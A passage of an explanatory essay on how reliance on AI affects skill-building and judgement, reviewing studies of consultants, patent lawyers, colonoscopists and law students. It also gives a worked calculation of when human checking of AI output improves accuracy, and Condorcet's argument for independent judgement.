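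Most of the consultants without AI solved that task, so many of those whom the AI misled could presumably have solved it too. Unaided skill doesn't help people who stop using it when an answer appears. In an experiment described in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically, even though the researchers had written questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people without AI.

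Experts seem to check AI's work more than novices do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often copied and pasted, delegated and skimmed. But people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

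*AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap* (2026) reports on an experiment at IG Group, a trading firm, where 78 employees wrote investment articles. AI saved everyone a great deal of time, but people who knew the subject still wrote better articles. The groups were small, with only 12 employees who did this kind of writing every day.

However, Daniel Schwarcz describes research with law students, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, in which even stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI, possibly because they were tired or deferred to it too much. Students who had used AI earlier, to understand the legal rules, did better later. Schwarcz is still wary of letting first-year students use it before they have the core skills.

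### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far of whether experts and novices learn differently from AI at work, a three-month trial reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* They recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and gave a random two-thirds of them an AI drafting assistant. The lawyers wrote patent drafts from made-up inventors' notes after 10 days and again after 90. Independent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

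Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that drafts by lawyers with AI were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90. After 90 days the lawyers also had to find and correct the faults in a patent application without AI. On this task, lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had been using AI scored 0.45 SD higher than similar lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Their scores spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

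In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" were able to improve their underlying skills. This would support teaching beginners the basics before they use AI.

But the result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, 17 in the group with AI and seven in the group without, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper. With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 SD either way, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers, but only 133 enrolled and 91 completed every part.

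The registered plan also included training the AI group to use the tool well, so some of the seniors' gain may come from the training. Google built the tool, paid for the study and employs six of its seven authors. It had no obvious reason to want a disappointing result for juniors, so that finding is somewhat more credible, but a larger trial would be more convincing than either argument. Experience doesn't always help, since the more experienced programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also learned less when they used AI.

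Even junior patent lawyers have a law degree and usually a technical one. If they do need more grounding before they can learn from AI at work, a 15-year-old writing a first history essay probably does too, but no trial has followed school students in this way.

### Losing a skill through disuse

People may also lose skills they already have. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who check for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, Scientific American reports. The centres then introduced an AI system that flagged possible adenomas on the screen, but it was available only on some days.

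| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the share of examinations in which the doctors found adenomas was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If disuse caused the whole fall, very experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months.

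The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that using AI eroded the doctors' skill. Even with AI, they found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. AI of this kind usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried, since they performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The researchers compared two periods and didn't randomise which doctors got used to AI, so they couldn't separate these explanations. The gap between days with and without AI in the second period isn't evidence of lost skill either, because a useful tool would produce that gap even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed.

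The study is a reasonable warning for hospitals, but it is only loosely relevant to homework because the doctors already had the skill and might recover it with practice. A student who has AI do her algebra from the start never learns it.

### Checking a better AI

Most of these studies used AI that is now out of date. By late 2026, the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. On most written homework, they do better than the student who would check their work.

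Some people conclude from this that checking will take more knowledge, because the remaining errors will be harder to spot. Others expect that people will no longer need many skills, as happened with long division. A small calculation shows that both can be right.

Suppose AI gets a share *p* of answers wrong. A person who checks them corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, but also spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. Checking raises accuracy only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. In this invented example, a novice corrects 30% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, while an expert corrects 80% and spoils 1%:

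| AI answers that are wrong | No checking | Novice checks | Expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.0% correct | 82.0% correct | 95.2% correct |
| 2% | 98.0% correct | 93.7% correct | 98.6% correct |
| 2%, and the expert corrects only 40% of them | 98.0% correct | – | 97.8% correct |

Even the novice helps somewhat with the weaker AI, and the expert helps a lot. With the better AI, the novice makes things worse and the expert adds only 0.6 points. If the remaining errors are also subtle enough to halve the expert's success, she makes things slightly worse too.

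Some errors do far more harm than others, so accuracy isn't all that matters. In the last row, out of 1,000 answers, the expert corrects 8 of the AI's 20 errors and makes about 10 correct answers wrong. A hospital might accept that if the 8 errors would have harmed patients and the 10 changes only lead to repeat tests, but checking a weekly newsletter this way would waste her time.

As AI improves, a little knowledge of a subject loses its value for checking AI's work sooner than deep knowledge does. This is awkward for schools because most homework produces only a little knowledge. The usual defence of such homework is that every expert starts as a novice. *The Capability Transfer* argues that when AI is usually right, deferring to it is sensible each time, but people who always defer miss the practice that would have made them experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises a similar concern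 that AI helps novices most while removing the conditions in which they would have become experts.

This defence depends on society still needing experts by the time today's students could become experts themselves. That seems likely in medicine and law for some years, if only because someone has to take responsibility for decisions. This need is much harder to predict over a whole career. A need for experts also doesn't mean that every student has to start working towards expertise in every subject.

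Long division became dispensable because calculators do it reliably and people can tell roughly what the answer should be. Memorising the exact commands of a programming language may be becoming dispensable too. Close reading and estimation would be among the last skills to lose their value, because students need close reading to understand an AI's answer and estimation to notice when a figure can't be right.

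American employers still pay more for workers with more schooling. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) describes a working paper by Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero on pay in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. In those occupations, the extra pay for each year of schooling has fallen by about half a percentage point since ChatGPT's release, or 7% of its earlier size. This implies a year of schooling still raises pay by roughly 7%. The pay gain from experience has grown for workers early in their careers and shrunk for those with more than about 18 years of experience.

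These figures fit the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than practical judgement. But wages measure what employers will pay for a degree, and that may depend more on who gets one than on what they learned. Nearly everyone in the data also finished school before chatbots existed, so the figures can't show what employers will pay for an education in which AI did the homework.

### Unaided ability outside work

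Parents who value reading and writing for their own sake can point out that writing often changes what the writer thinks. Fourie argues that academic writing produces both a manuscript and the author's own judgement. He thinks AI can safely do some of the work, such as polishing the English of a researcher who writes in a second language. But if AI puts the problem into words before the writer does, the result can be "a better text and a weaker judge". A student who asks a chatbot whether Britain abolished the slave trade for moral or economic reasons may get a good essay but never find out what she would have concluded herself.

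Citizens also need judgement when they can't consult a chatbot or shouldn't rely on one. A juror usually has to decide based on the evidence she heard in court. A voter can ask AI to explain a tax proposal, but she has to decide for herself how much to care about fairness or growth. She will also get little feedback if the explanation was slanted, whereas a programmer finds out when the code fails.

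Another argument for independent judgement is mathematical and goes back to the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all follow one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

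Real voters are not independent, since they read the same newspapers and listen to their friends. Many political questions have no right answer, and a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would beat the crowd. The example still shows a harm that no individual would notice, because each voter who switches to the chatbot becomes more likely to be right.

AI can also make people more independent. Someone who reads slowly or left school early may follow a political argument for the first time because a chatbot explained it, and she can ask it for the opposing argument. For citizenship, her ability to question the explanation probably matters most, and that takes some knowledge of her own but not the ability to do everything unaided.

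This view supports unaided practice in some subjects much more than in others. It is a good reason to have students write their own arguments and learn enough statistics to doubt a headline, but a poor reason to make them all factorise quadratics by hand. Nobody seems to have tested whether students who do homework without AI become more independent voters or jurors.
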